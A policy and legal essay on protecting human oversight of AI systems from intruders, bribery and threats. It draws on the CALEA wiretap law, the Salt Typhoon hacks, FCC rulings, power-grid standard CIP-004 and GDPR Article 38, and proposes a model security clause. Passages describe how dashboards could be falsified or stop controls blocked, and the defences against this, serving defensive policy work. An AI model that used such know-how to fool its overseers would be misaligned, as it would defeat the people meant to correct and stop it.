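Suppose the manager of the welfare office watches a dashboard that shows how many of the month's 10,000 payments the AI system has put on hold. The usual figure is 300, but after a faulty update the system holds 2,000. If the dashboard goes blank, the manager will probably call the software company and may pause the system as a precaution. If an intruder has made the dashboard show 300, she has no reason to do either. A law that secured only the pause button would not help her, because she wouldn't know that she needed to press it.

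The office's bank could provide a second source. Its records would show 8,000 payments instead of the usual 9,700, and an intruder who controlled the dashboard would have to falsify the bank's records too. Claimants who call to ask about their money are another source, though a slower one.

A second dashboard that takes its figures from the same server would also show 300, so it would help no more than having a second person review a falsified screen.

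### When there is no patient to look at

A nurse can see that a patient is pale or short of breath, but she may not notice an early change in heart rhythm, which is one reason hospitals use monitors. She can still take the patient's pulse by hand or fetch another monitor.

People who oversee AI vary more in what they can check for themselves. A doctor who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan can look at the scan, and a recruiter can read the application that a hiring system rejected. A bank employee who reviews credit decisions can ask an applicant for payslips, which would reveal a falsified income. But the employee has no direct way to check a prediction that the applicant won't repay, because if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

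If checking every decision against a second source is too expensive, an organisation can check a random sample. Suppose a bank compares 2% of its AI system's decisions with the original documents. If an intruder has falsified the data behind 100 decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the intruder has falsified only 10, the chance falls to about 18%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large attacks, but it would probably miss someone who falsifies data to get a few particular loans.

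If there is no second source to check readings against, the organisation has to rely on protecting the channel. The FDA and CISA both recommended separate networks for GE's equipment, and the same measure would suit many AI dashboards. It would make it harder for an intruder who gets into a company's email to reach the overseers' screens. But separation is rarely complete, because a central station may need to exchange data with other hospital systems. CISA advised hospitals to allow only the necessary traffic. A separate network also doesn't reveal false readings, and an intruder who gets into it may reach every device on it because the devices remain connected to each other.

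A message authentication code, the check that let Alice detect changes to her message, can do that in some cases. If a central station displays "no data" in place of any reading that fails the check, the nurse sees that a reading is missing instead of seeing a forged one. German law has a similar effect for driverless vehicles, which must stop if someone interferes with their radio link. The check wouldn't have been enough for the Contec monitor, though, because an intruder who controls the monitor's software can falsify a reading before the monitor attaches the authentication code.

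None of these measures protects the nurse from bribes or threats. The alerts about GE and Contec concern equipment, and a nurse who has been bribed or threatened can silence a genuine alarm even on a secure monitor. A second source guards against this only if someone else checks it, as when a finance department compares the bank's records with the welfare office's dashboard.

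## Wiretap systems required by US law, and the duty to secure them

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires US telephone companies to build in a way for authorities to wiretap with legal authorisation, known as lawful interception. Like a stop button on an AI system, this lets someone outside the normal operation step in. One sentence of the Act governs who may switch on a wiretap. It emerged in 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone companies' networks, and US officials have since disagreed about whether that sentence also requires the companies to keep intruders out.

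### How a lawful wiretap works

Congress passed CALEA because digital and mobile phones were making it harder for police to carry out wiretaps that courts had approved. When police bring a court order to a phone company, an employee checks the order and switches on the interception. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, explains in its *CEFS User Manual* (2024) that the network then separates the suspect's calls from everyone else's and delivers them to the police. In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband and internet phone companies.

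Section 103 of the Act requires the company's network to be able to deliver the suspect's communications, along with data about who called whom, without the suspect noticing. The company must also protect other people's communications and any information about the surveillance itself. The police can't dictate the design of the equipment, and a company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying.

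Section 105 governs the activation of wiretaps. It covers any interception of communications, or access to call-identifying information such as the number dialled, within a company's "switching premises", where it routes calls. The company must ensure that either can be activated only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and with the "affirmative intervention" of one of its own officers or employees, who must follow the FCC's rules. The section, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, contains no other requirements.

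The employee is a human check on the police, because a detective without a valid order can't start a wiretap alone. But the section doesn't mention hackers, passwords or software updates. One could read it as only a rule against wiretaps without paperwork, or as a duty to stop anyone else from listening in. The difference hardly matters if a wiretap can only be started by an employee at the switch, but it matters a great deal once someone can reach the equipment through a network.

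The FCC's detailed rules mostly concern employees. According to the FCC's *CALEA System Security and Integrity (SSI) Policies & Procedures Plan* (2024), a checklist for companies, each company must name a senior person responsible for wiretaps whom the police can reach at any hour. For every wiretap, it must record the phone number, the start time, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed it and the employee in charge. The checklist doesn't cover passwords, updates or separate networks. The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2025) requires a company to tell the affected law enforcement agencies within a reasonable time if somebody compromises a wiretap, but doesn't require it to tell the customers whose calls the intruder heard.

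These rules protect better against a bribed employee than against an outside intruder. That is roughly the reverse of the EU AI Act, which covers outsiders who tamper with the technology fairly well but hardly covers a bribed reviewer. A phone company employee who took money to tap somebody's phone would have to leave a gap in the records or forge an entry naming a police officer, while an intruder who came in through the network wouldn't need to touch the records.

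### What the Salt Typhoon hackers reached

The public learned in September 2024 of the intrusions by hackers who became known as Salt Typhoon. That November, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The agencies didn't say whether the hackers had used the wiretap equipment itself to listen to anyone.

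Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, said in January 2025 that the hackers had breached nine US companies and exposed data about the calls and messages of more than a million Americans. The FCC later said the campaign had breached at least eight US companies and affected dozens of countries. Rosenworcel also said that, according to intelligence officials, the hackers had listened to calls and read texts of senior officials, including people from both 2024 presidential campaigns. About the wiretaps, she said only that reports suggested the breach might have exposed which phone numbers were under surveillance.

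Press accounts go further. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers breached the wiretap systems of several companies and obtained personal communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance. It also reports that several hundred organisations were told they might be at risk, which does not establish that hackers got into all of them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, claims that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA required, but officials have confirmed less than that. A senior FBI official said the hackers had reached the wiretap systems, but had not necessarily got in there first, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two companies, they had been in other parts of the network first. Fortune (2024) reported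 that officials also thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, beyond anything to do with surveillance orders. The companies would therefore probably have lost call records even without CALEA.

CALEA did give the hackers something extra to look for, because the FCC's rules require each company to keep a record of every wiretap, including the phone number and the type of legal authority. These records protect customers against corrupt employees, but a foreign spy agency could also use them to learn which of its agents' phones the Americans are tapping, then warn those agents and keep using the others. It isn't clear from the official statement whether the hackers copied these records. Still, anyone who requires logs of human oversight should expect that some attackers will want to read them.

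Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning was in a withheld report by the government's cyber agency, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. It concerned telecommunications networks in general, so it doesn't show that anyone foresaw an attack on the wiretap systems.

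### The January 2025 ruling

After the intrusions became public, members of Congress asked the FCC to rethink its wiretap rules. Rosenworcel and Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner, avoided the question, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC leaders skirt call for wiretap security reform* (2024). The FCC did act on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, over the dissents of Carr and another commissioner, Nathan Simington.

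The FCC's decision, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), had two parts. The first, which took effect immediately, was a declaratory ruling, an official interpretation of existing law. The FCC concluded that section 105 already required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It reasoned that a company required to "ensure" that only authorised interceptions happen must prevent all others, whoever attempts them.

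The FCC also relied on the drafting history. Earlier bills would have applied the duty only to "court ordered or lawfully authorized" interceptions. Congress dropped those words and wrote "any interception", which suggests that it wanted to cover unlawful ones too. This is a good argument, although legislators sometimes cut words just because they seem redundant.

The interpretation had some precedent. In 1999 the FCC had concluded that companies must ensure that only lawful interceptions take place on their premises. In 2019 it had written that companies "appear to have a duty" to avoid equipment from suppliers who might spy through it. The ruling extended this reasoning from the equipment a company buys to how it runs its network. The FCC thought a company was unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and fixing known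 weaknesses.

The second part of the decision proposed binding rules. Companies would have to write plans for managing cybersecurity and supply chain risks, have a senior officer sign them, and certify every year that they had carried them out. The FCC could ask to see a plan, and an unreasonable plan would itself break the rules. The proposal covered far more than phone companies. It included radio stations, which have no wiretaps to protect, and for those the FCC relied on other laws.

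The FCC put the cost at no more than $514 million a year. It reached most of that figure by assuming that each of about 55,700 businesses would spend 100 hours a year on the work, at roughly $9,000 each. A small radio station might write and update a plan in that time. A national phone company would need far more than 100 hours to secure its network, so the estimate was probably much too low for the companies that Salt Typhoon had breached.

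### Whether the FCC had misread section 105

In February 2025, three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider the ruling. EPIC opposed the request, and in July its staff and representatives of Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute met with the FCC to support the ruling, as EPIC (2025) reports. On 20 November 2025 the FCC, by then chaired by Carr, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The FCC gave its reasons in a second document with the same title, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

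The majority first objected that section 105 covers only interceptions "effected within its switching premises", while the January ruling covered the entire network. The majority is right about the wording, and parts of the January ruling omitted that limit from the duty.

But the phrase limits where the interception takes place, and doesn't clearly limit where the company has to take precautions. An intruder who enters through a company's office computers and then reaches a switch has still intercepted calls at the switch, so protecting the switch can require securing those computers too. The FCC warned in January that a well-protected switch in an unprotected network would remain vulnerable. A narrower ruling, covering only the switches and whatever could give an intruder control of them, would have fitted the text better.

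The majority's second objection was that "interception" means listening in while a communication is taking place, not copying stored data. Courts have read the Wiretap Act, which supplies CALEA's definition, that way. Passwords and access limits protect stored data as well as live calls, so the majority thought a ruling that required them went too far. This conclusion is weaker than the premise, because these safeguards can be necessary to protect live calls even if they also protect stored data.

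The two readings would probably cover different kinds of loss as follows.

| What an intruder might take | January 2025 reading | November 2025 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Live calls | Yes | Probably, at the switching premises |
| Stored messages | Probably | No |
| Call records | Yes | Doubtful |
| Information about who is under surveillance | Only indirectly | No |

It is unclear whether section 105 protects call records. They show who called whom, which is call-identifying information, but a company may store them far from any switch. The last row matters most for national security. A court order that names a suspect is neither an intercepted call nor call-identifying information, so section 105 doesn't protect it directly on either reading. Section 103 comes closer to protecting it, because it requires companies to protect information about the government's surveillance. But the FCC based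 its ruling on section 105, and a company can comply with section 103 by following the industry's own standard.

The word "activated" also fits the narrower reading better. An employee activates a wiretap, and so does an intruder who misuses the wiretap equipment, but the word is a less natural description of a thief copying data from elsewhere in the network. The text therefore supports a duty to secure the wiretap system more strongly than a duty to secure everything a phone company owns.

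In its published reasons, the majority didn't address the words that Congress dropped in 1994. It also didn't explain how a company that doesn't protect its equipment from intruders could ensure that nobody activates an unlawful wiretap. The majority showed that the January ruling was too broad, but not that section 105 imposes no security duty at all.

### Enforcement without rules

The majority also argued that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules, and that it can adopt rules only after seeking public comment. The text favours the majority on enforcement. Congress told the FCC to make rules to carry out CALEA and allowed it to punish breaches of those rules, but the power to enforce the Act itself appears to belong to the courts. The FCC would therefore have had trouble fining a phone company that ignored the January ruling.

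However, this is an argument for making rules, and the majority also withdrew the rules that the FCC had proposed on the same day. The FCC never published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the comment period never began. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who cast the dissenting vote, said her colleagues had declined her offer to work on bipartisan rules (Gomez, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). Her offer would have solved the lack of public comment, if that was the problem.

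Another reason the majority withdrew the proposal was that it considered a single set of rules for all its licensees a bad idea.

### Vague or inflexible

The majority criticised the ruling as vague because it didn't tell companies which weaknesses to fix first, and as inflexible because it applied to every company regardless of size or risk. A rule can have both faults. A rule against ever being late, for example, allows no exceptions, but it is still vague if it doesn't define "late".

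The charge of vagueness is fair. A company could take every sensible precaution and still breach a duty to prevent "all" unauthorised interception. US medical device law instead requires a "reasonable assurance" of security, which a company can provide even if it later suffers an attack that nobody could have been expected to stop.

The criticism of inflexibility is only partly true of the ruling and barely true of the proposal. Even a tiny phone company can afford the precautions the ruling gives as examples, such as changing default passwords. Under the proposal, each company could have designed its own plan and chosen its precautions from any established source, as long as together they covered the main tasks of managing cyber risk. Smaller companies would have had an extra year. The FCC asked whether it should require specific precautions instead, but it didn't propose that.

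The industry associations argued that the ruling made it harder for companies to respond quickly to threats, and called it prescriptive and counterproductive in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). A detailed rule can become outdated, and a company might spend time documenting an old precaution when it should be working on a new one. It is harder to see how the duty to fix known weaknesses would slow a company down.

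### Voluntary cooperation and the dissent

The majority preferred to rely on cooperation. Since the intrusions, phone companies had agreed to fix weak equipment faster, review who had access to it, search for intruders and share information about threats. The majority considered this a significant improvement since January.

It may well be one, but most of the evidence came from the companies. The majority relied heavily on a letter from the three associations that had asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. According to the letter, companies took these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". Several of the majority's own statements concern only "some carriers". The FCC published no figures on how many companies had taken each step, and cited no independent check.

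Gomez supported cooperation but thought it wasn't enough without enforceable duties. She argued that if voluntary efforts had been enough, Salt Typhoon wouldn't have succeeded. This is persuasive about the past, since companies had been cooperating with the government for years. The majority could answer that companies cooperate more seriously now that they have seen what can happen. But Gomez argued that nobody would be able to tell, because the FCC had set no goals or milestones. This is the most practical point in her dissent, and the FCC could have answered it by publishing a few targets.

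She also pointed out that the majority listed security duties that phone companies already have under securities law and state law. She inferred that the FCC accepts mandatory rules in principle and that the existing ones hadn't fixed the weaknesses. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show that the January ruling would have done better. The majority called the weaknesses avoidable, which suggests that basic precautions would have helped, though a company can neglect precautions even when the law requires them.

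Gomez read section 105 as an affirmative cybersecurity duty, but she gave little reasoning beyond quoting it and didn't explain how the duty could extend beyond the switching premises. Her claim that the vote left Americans less protected than on the day the breach came to light is also doubtful, because the January ruling didn't exist yet and the companies have improved at least some of their defences since.

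In one respect, though, the legal position may be worse than before. Until 2025 the FCC had suggested that section 105 included some duty to keep intruders out, though nobody had settled how far that duty went. Now a phone company accused of neglecting it can cite the FCC's opinion that the broad reading of section 105 is wrong. The older rules on authorisation and records still apply.

### Developments in 2026

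The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal adopted on 30 April 2026, would take away the general permission to offer domestic service that companies on the agency's list of security threats now have. This would affect who may run a network, but not how well other companies must protect theirs.

In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill in response to Salt Typhoon. It would set up a working group of companies, experts and officials within a federal agency to write best practices for the telecom industry. The group would have 18 months to write them and would review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Both the practices and certification by independent assessors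 would be voluntary, as The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* also reports.

If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first best practices might not appear until July 2028, almost four years after the public learned of the intrusions. Federal officials warned in 2026 that the hackers were still a threat. The certificate could have some effect if large customers, such as government departments, bought only from certified companies, but a company that had neglected its wiretap system could choose not to apply.

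The January ruling imposed a requirement on phone companies but lasted only ten months. The bill would be a statute, so a new majority at the FCC couldn't undo it, but it wouldn't require phone companies to do anything.

### Why the implied duty didn't last

The FCC had based a demanding duty on a sentence that Congress wrote before most people had used the internet. The sentence doesn't mention cybersecurity, so reasonable people could disagree about what it required, and replacing two or three commissioners was enough to change the FCC's interpretation. The FDA had similarly inferred a security duty from an old regulation, but its interpretation held until Congress wrote the duty into a statute.

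The hurried procedure made the ruling easier to undo. If the FCC had adopted rules after public comment, a later majority would normally have had to repeal them through the same process and give reasons that a court could review. That might have taken a year or more and would have given supporters a chance to object, though a determined majority could still have repealed the rules.

The EU AI Act has a comparable weakness. If the European Commission's guidelines interpreted "effectively" in Article 14 as including a security duty, a later Commission could withdraw that interpretation. The Act's express cybersecurity duty would remain, so protection against bribery and threats would weaken most.

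### Where wiretaps differ from AI oversight

Salt Typhoon is a warning about any access point that the law requires. CALEA made hundreds of companies build similar wiretap systems, so a spy agency knew in advance that they existed and roughly what they contained. A law that required a remote stop control in every AI system would give spy agencies the same advance knowledge. German law addresses this risk by requiring driverless vehicles to have a radio link and, in the same section, requiring that the link be protected. Congress required wiretap systems but left the duty to protect them implicit.

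The comparison has an important limit, however, because a wiretap system serves investigators, while human oversight of AI is meant to protect the people the AI affects, such as the families whose benefits the welfare office's software puts on hold. A wiretap system may protect the public indirectly by helping the police catch criminals, but the person whose calls it intercepts gains nothing from it.

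Privacy campaigners can reasonably argue that if phone companies can't protect their wiretap systems, Congress should stop requiring them. The police would lose evidence, but callers would be safer from spies. The same argument doesn't work for Anna and Jonas's pause button, because removing it would stop intruders from misusing it but would also leave nobody able to release the families' payments after a faulty update.

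Some kinds of AI oversight are closer to wiretaps. If a regulator had permanent remote access to the welfare office's records to investigate the software company, that access would mainly serve the regulator, and an intruder could use it to read claimants' data. Legislators could reasonably ask whether the regulator needs permanent access, or whether inspectors could examine the records at the office instead.

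## What a security duty for AI oversight could say, and the objections to it

A legislature could make a security duty more durable than the FCC's rescinded wiretap ruling by writing it into the law on AI. The clause below uses the EU AI Act's terms and is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

### A model clause

1. **Information.** The provider shall give reasonable assurance that overseers can tell when someone has altered or cut off the information they receive from the system. The deployer shall do the same for any software of its own that displays this information.
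2. **Stop commands.** The provider shall give reasonable assurance that authorised overseers can stop the system whenever they need to, and that unauthorised people can neither command the system nor block a stop.
3. **Fallback.** The provider shall specify a safe response for when overseers can't see or command the system. The deployer shall prepare and practise a way to limit harm without the system's own controls.
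4. **People.** Deployers, and providers whose staff can reach the oversight controls, shall check people's identity and suitability before giving them access, and remove the access within 24 hours when they leave. They shall take reasonable steps against bribery, offer a confidential way to hand over a case and report a threat, and not penalise anyone for using oversight powers in good faith.
5. **Reporting.** A provider or deployer that discovers a compromise of the oversight, or a serious attempt at one, shall tell the other and the authority within 15 days, even if nobody came to harm.
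6. **Scale.** These measures shall match the harm that compromised oversight could cause and the number of people it could affect. They shall not unreasonably delay an urgent stop. Measures that a company already takes under cybersecurity law count towards this article.

The words "reasonable assurance" come from US medical device law, and they avoid the absolute duty that the FCC's ruling seemed to impose.

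The clause would fill the gaps in the welfare office's duties as follows.

| Gap in the existing law | Part | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly has to protect the older case-management software | 1 | The office |
| A disabled pause button may fall outside Article 15 | 2 | The software company |
| The office needs no other way to release held payments | 3 | The office |
| No specific rule covers a former employee's login | 4 | The office |
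| No specific rule covers a bribed or threatened reviewer | 4 | The office |
| Nobody has to report an attack that harmed no one | 5 | Whoever discovers it |

Part 1 requires overseers to be able to detect tampering, because a false reading can do more damage than a blank screen. A provider might attach an authentication code to each flag and show a warning if the code doesn't match. The office could meet its half of the duty by buying software that checks the code, or by having Anna and Jonas compare a sample of flags with the original records. Sampling would also help if an intruder controlled the AI system itself and could attach valid codes to false flags.

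Part 2 covers both an intruder who commands the system and one who stops an overseer from commanding it. Protecting against the first can make the second worse, because a login that keeps strangers out may also fail when Anna needs it. If a provider had to prevent only unauthorised commands, it could add access controls without considering this risk. The clause lets the deployer decide whom to authorise, so a bus company could authorise every passenger to stop the bus.

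Part 3 requires practice because a plan that looks sound on paper can still fail. If the welfare office rehearsed releasing the held payments through its bank, it might learn that the bank needs the signature of a manager who is on holiday. The software company also has to decide what the system does when the reviewers lose contact with it. The system might stop placing new holds.

Part 4's steps against bribery could include assigning cases at random and sending disagreements between reviewers to a supervisor. The clause doesn't list them, because an office with two reviewers needs different measures from a bank with two hundred.

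Part 5 requires the provider and deployer to warn each other as well as the authority. If one of a software company's 50 customers were attacked, the company could then warn the other 49. The phrase "serious attempt" needs examples, because without them offices might report every mistyped password.

Experience with the power grid supports the second half of part 6. Under US rules, a control centre must meet stricter security standards if it controls generators with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes companies that ran more than 500 small generators, which together exceeded that threshold. Some companies had left their small generators out of the calculation. Similarly, a firm with ten employees might review AI decisions for 500 small employers.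 A law based only on the firm's size, or on each employer separately, would understate how many decisions one bribe could affect.

Article 14 of the AI Act already requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use (text in the appendix to Langer and colleagues). Part 6 would add to these factors the number of people a single compromise could affect.

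### Background checks and access in the US power grid

The closest precedent for part 4's rules on access is *CIP-004-7*, the current standard for people who work with the computer systems that control the US power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes such standards, and companies must follow them once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008.

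Suppose a power company hires Maria to work in a control room. Before giving her a login or letting her enter the room alone, the company must confirm her identity and check her criminal record for the past seven years. The check covers where she lives now and anywhere else she lived for at least six months in a row during that time. If the company can't complete the check, perhaps because she lived abroad, it must do as much as possible and record why it couldn't do the rest.

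The company also needs criteria for evaluating what it finds, but NERC doesn't specify which convictions should disqualify Maria. The company must repeat the check at least every seven years. If Maria works for a contractor, the power company must verify that the contractor checked her properly.

Maria must complete training before she gets access, and again at least every 15 months. The training covers nine subjects, including visitors, handling sensitive information, and recognising and responding to security incidents. The company must also remind its staff of good security practice each quarter, and a poster may be enough.

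Every quarter, the company checks that each person with access has an authorisation on record. At least every 15 months, it checks that nobody's account allows more than the job requires. If Maria leaves, the company must end her remote access and her ability to enter alone within 24 hours. If she moves to another job, it must end that access by the end of the day after it decides she no longer needs it.

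These rules apply only to the more important systems. A company whose systems all have a low potential impact on the grid is exempt from CIP-004.

NERC grades some violations by the number of people involved. Giving one person access without the required assessment is a violation of lower severity, while doing so for four or more people is severe. Inspectors can apply this scale easily, but it ignores people's roles and the size of the company. Four cleaners count for more than one chief operator, and four people count the same in a company of 50 as in one of 5,000.

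Applied to the welfare office, CIP-004 would have required it to close the former employee's account within a day. Both CIP-004 and Germany's vetting of technical supervisors would do much less to protect against bribes or threats.

### How well CIP-004 has worked

Companies often break the standard, though the number of violations is hard to interpret. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, which monitors compliance in the western part of the grid, lists CIP-004 among the standards that companies most often self-report breaking. It also reports that self-reports under the whole group of cybersecurity standards rose by 50% in four years.

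But WECC points out that strong internal controls can also affect the number of reports. A company that checks its access list every week will find more forgotten logins than one that rarely looks. New versions of a standard and problems shared by related companies affect the number too. In its February figures, WECC found that a growing share of reports on the most-reported standards came from medium-risk companies, whose responsibilities are changing as the grid changes.

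Grid companies seem to have more trouble with cybersecurity rules than with other rules. Five of the cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. The operations and planning standard with the most reported violations accounted for 89.

Stradford and Miller (2026), writing for a consultancy, identify the 24-hour limit as a common problem under CIP-004. They blame poor coordination between the personnel, computer and compliance departments. For instance, Maria might hand in her badge on Friday afternoon, and the computer department might not hear about it until Monday. Consultants have an interest in describing compliance as difficult, but FERC's auditors have found similar problems.

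FERC's past recommendations include checking contractors better (2017), keeping better training records (2019), revoking access properly (2020) and making the process for verifying access clearer (2021). These audits covered different companies, so the recommendations don't prove that anyone repeated a mistake, but they do suggest that a simple rule about logins remains hard to follow more than a decade after it became mandatory.

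In its 2025 audits, FERC found that most of the companies' security procedures met the requirements, but two companies that used cloud services to control access couldn't show that they complied with CIP-004. FERC explains that a power company may be unable to confirm the identity and background checks of a cloud company's employees because it doesn't manage those employees.

AI deployers would often face the same difficulty. The welfare office can vet Anna and Jonas, but it can't easily vet an engineer at the software company who could disable the pause button. Part 4 of the clause therefore also binds providers whose staff can reach the controls. If the provider rents computers from a cloud company, it would need a contract that requires the cloud company to vet its own staff and prove that it has done so.

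All this evidence concerns compliance. No one knows whether CIP-004 has prevented any sabotage, because people a company rejects never get the chance to attempt it.

### Protection for data protection officers

CIP-004 protects the grid from its own staff, while Article 38 of the GDPR protects a member of staff from the employer. Many organisations that process personal data must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. It must also provide the necessary resources, let the officer report directly to top management, and avoid assigning other duties that create a conflict of interest.

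The model clause borrows the ban on penalties but not the ban on instructions. Jonas's managers must be able to tell him to follow benefit law, because he decides whether people get money, whereas a data protection officer gives advice. But the clause would stop them from denying him a promotion for pausing the system in good faith over what turned out to be a false alarm. The clause would also have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from overruling an algorithm.

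A German case illustrates the limits of Article 38. In 2018 the company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, citing a reorganisation. German law allows employers to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason, and lower courts held that the reorganisation wasn't one. After the company appealed, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that EU law permits this stricter protection, provided it doesn't keep in place an officer who lacks the necessary abilities or fails to do the job.

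The officer needed the German rule because Article 38 forbids only penalties for performing the officer's tasks. An employer can usually name another reason, and the officer may find it hard to prove the real one. A legislature could strengthen the ban by requiring the employer to prove its reason whenever it penalises an overseer shortly after an intervention. The court's proviso matters for AI oversight too, because protection against dismissal shouldn't cover a reviewer who takes bribes.

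The European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, published broader evidence in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report covers a survey with more than 17,000 replies. Most officers reported that nobody instructed them on how to do their job. But the authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct access to top management.

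These results are moderately encouraging, but they come largely from questionnaires, and an officer who feared her employer might not have told a regulator so. They also can't show how many officers kept quiet about a problem to avoid trouble, which is the harm Article 38 is meant to prevent.

Neither precedent deals with an outsider who threatens an overseer, so the confidential handover in part 4 is the least tested provision of the clause. Anna could pass the case to a supervisor without recording the reason where colleagues can see it, but the man who threatened her would still learn from the outcome that she hadn't done what he wanted. The handover would therefore work best if claimants didn't know who reviewed their cases, which some countries' administrative law may not allow.

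### Guidance, a standard or an amendment

A government could introduce such a duty by interpreting the existing law, by adopting a technical standard or by amending the law.

| Route | Speed | Force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Months | Not binding, but influential | The regulator can withdraw it |
| Technical standard | Usually years | Voluntary in the EU, mandatory for the US grid | Long, even when it becomes outdated |
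| Amendment | Months to years | Binding | Only the legislature can repeal it |

Guidance is the quickest route, and the European Commission already has to write guidelines on the relevant articles. Those guidelines could include most of parts 1 and 2 as an explanation of what "effectively" means in Article 14. They couldn't create part 5, because Article 73 defines which incidents companies must report, and guidance can't extend that definition.

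How long guidance lasts depends on whether later officials agree with it, as they did at the FDA but not at the FCC. Guidance probably has a better chance of lasting if it stays close to the text and companies have had the chance to comment on it.

Standards take much longer. In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve revised cybersecurity standards. FERC approved 11 of them on 19 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). That is about 44 months from the request to the effective date, not counting drafting.

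The revision's main purpose was to let companies use virtualisation and other new technologies securely (FERC, 2026). Virtualisation means running several simulated computers on one machine, and other industries had relied on it for many years. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that the new versions give companies more flexibility but also new responsibilities, including under CIP-004. FERC's auditors say that the standards now in force make no provision for cloud services. A standard can therefore stay in force so long that it obstructs reasonable ways of working, which would be a serious problem in a field that changes as fast as AI.

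In the EU, a harmonised standard would also cover only part of the clause, because the presumption of compliance applies only to Articles 8 to 15, which concern the system and its provider. A standard could specify how to authenticate a stop command, but it couldn't require the welfare office to vet Jonas or protect Anna.

An amendment could include all six parts. It need not be slow, since the Digital Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force. But in that case legislators were trying to postpone duties before a deadline, and it is easier to agree on postponing duties than on adding one. The AI Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. Businesses that had just won a simplification of the Act would probably resist an addition to it.

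The routes can also be combined. An amendment could state the duty in a few sentences and leave the technical details to a standard, while guidance helped companies in the meantime. The amendment would put the parts of the duty about people, which have the weakest basis in existing law, into the form that is hardest to undo.

### Duplication and the cost to small deployers

The objection is right about managing passwords, encrypting data and keeping intruders out, which general security law already requires of many organisations. Under the last sentence of the clause, the welfare office could show an inspector the records it already keeps for the GDPR, and demanding a second set would waste everyone's time. But general security law hardly covers the fallback, the threatened reviewer or the report of an attack that harmed nobody, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

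The burden on small deployers is a more serious problem. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about oversight requirements could be especially hard on small businesses without a compliance department, and might discourage them from using AI. Words such as "reasonable" and "suitability" in the clause could add to that uncertainty.

Suppose a deployer needs 40 hours to write its procedures, whatever its size, and another 6 hours a year for each overseer's checks and training. A recruitment agency with two overseers would spend 52 hours in the first year, or 26 for each. A bank with 200 would spend 1,240 hours, or about 6 for each. Writing the procedures takes 40 of the agency's 52 hours, so the provider could remove much of the burden by supplying a ready-made set with the product.

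Exempting small deployers would be simpler, but the ten-person firm that reviews decisions for 500 employers shows why size is a poor measure of risk. An exemption based on risk can also impose new requirements abruptly. FERC describes companies that used cloud services for their low-impact systems, as the rules allow, and then added equipment that moved those systems into a higher category, whose requirements the cloud services couldn't meet. Duties that increase gradually would avoid such a jump.

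Some precautions also work badly in a small office, whatever they cost. If an office with two reviewers assigns each case to one of them at random, a fraudster who has bribed one has a 50% chance of success. With 20 reviewers, the chance is 5%. The objection about cost therefore supports giving small deployers less paperwork and more help, but it is a poor reason to let them leave a former employee's login open.

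### No record of attacks

Nobody has published a count of attacks on AI oversight, so a legislature would be regulating a danger whose size it doesn't know. Few incidents are reported even on the power grid, an obvious target. NERC received only one report of a cybersecurity incident under the grid's reporting standard in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). The industry's centre for sharing security information received fewer incident reports that year than in any other year on record.

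These figures could mean that attackers rarely try, that the security standards work, or that companies don't report attacks. In 2023 FERC's auditors reminded companies to report incidents and attempted compromises, which suggests that at least some hadn't done so. The medical device databases had a similar weakness.

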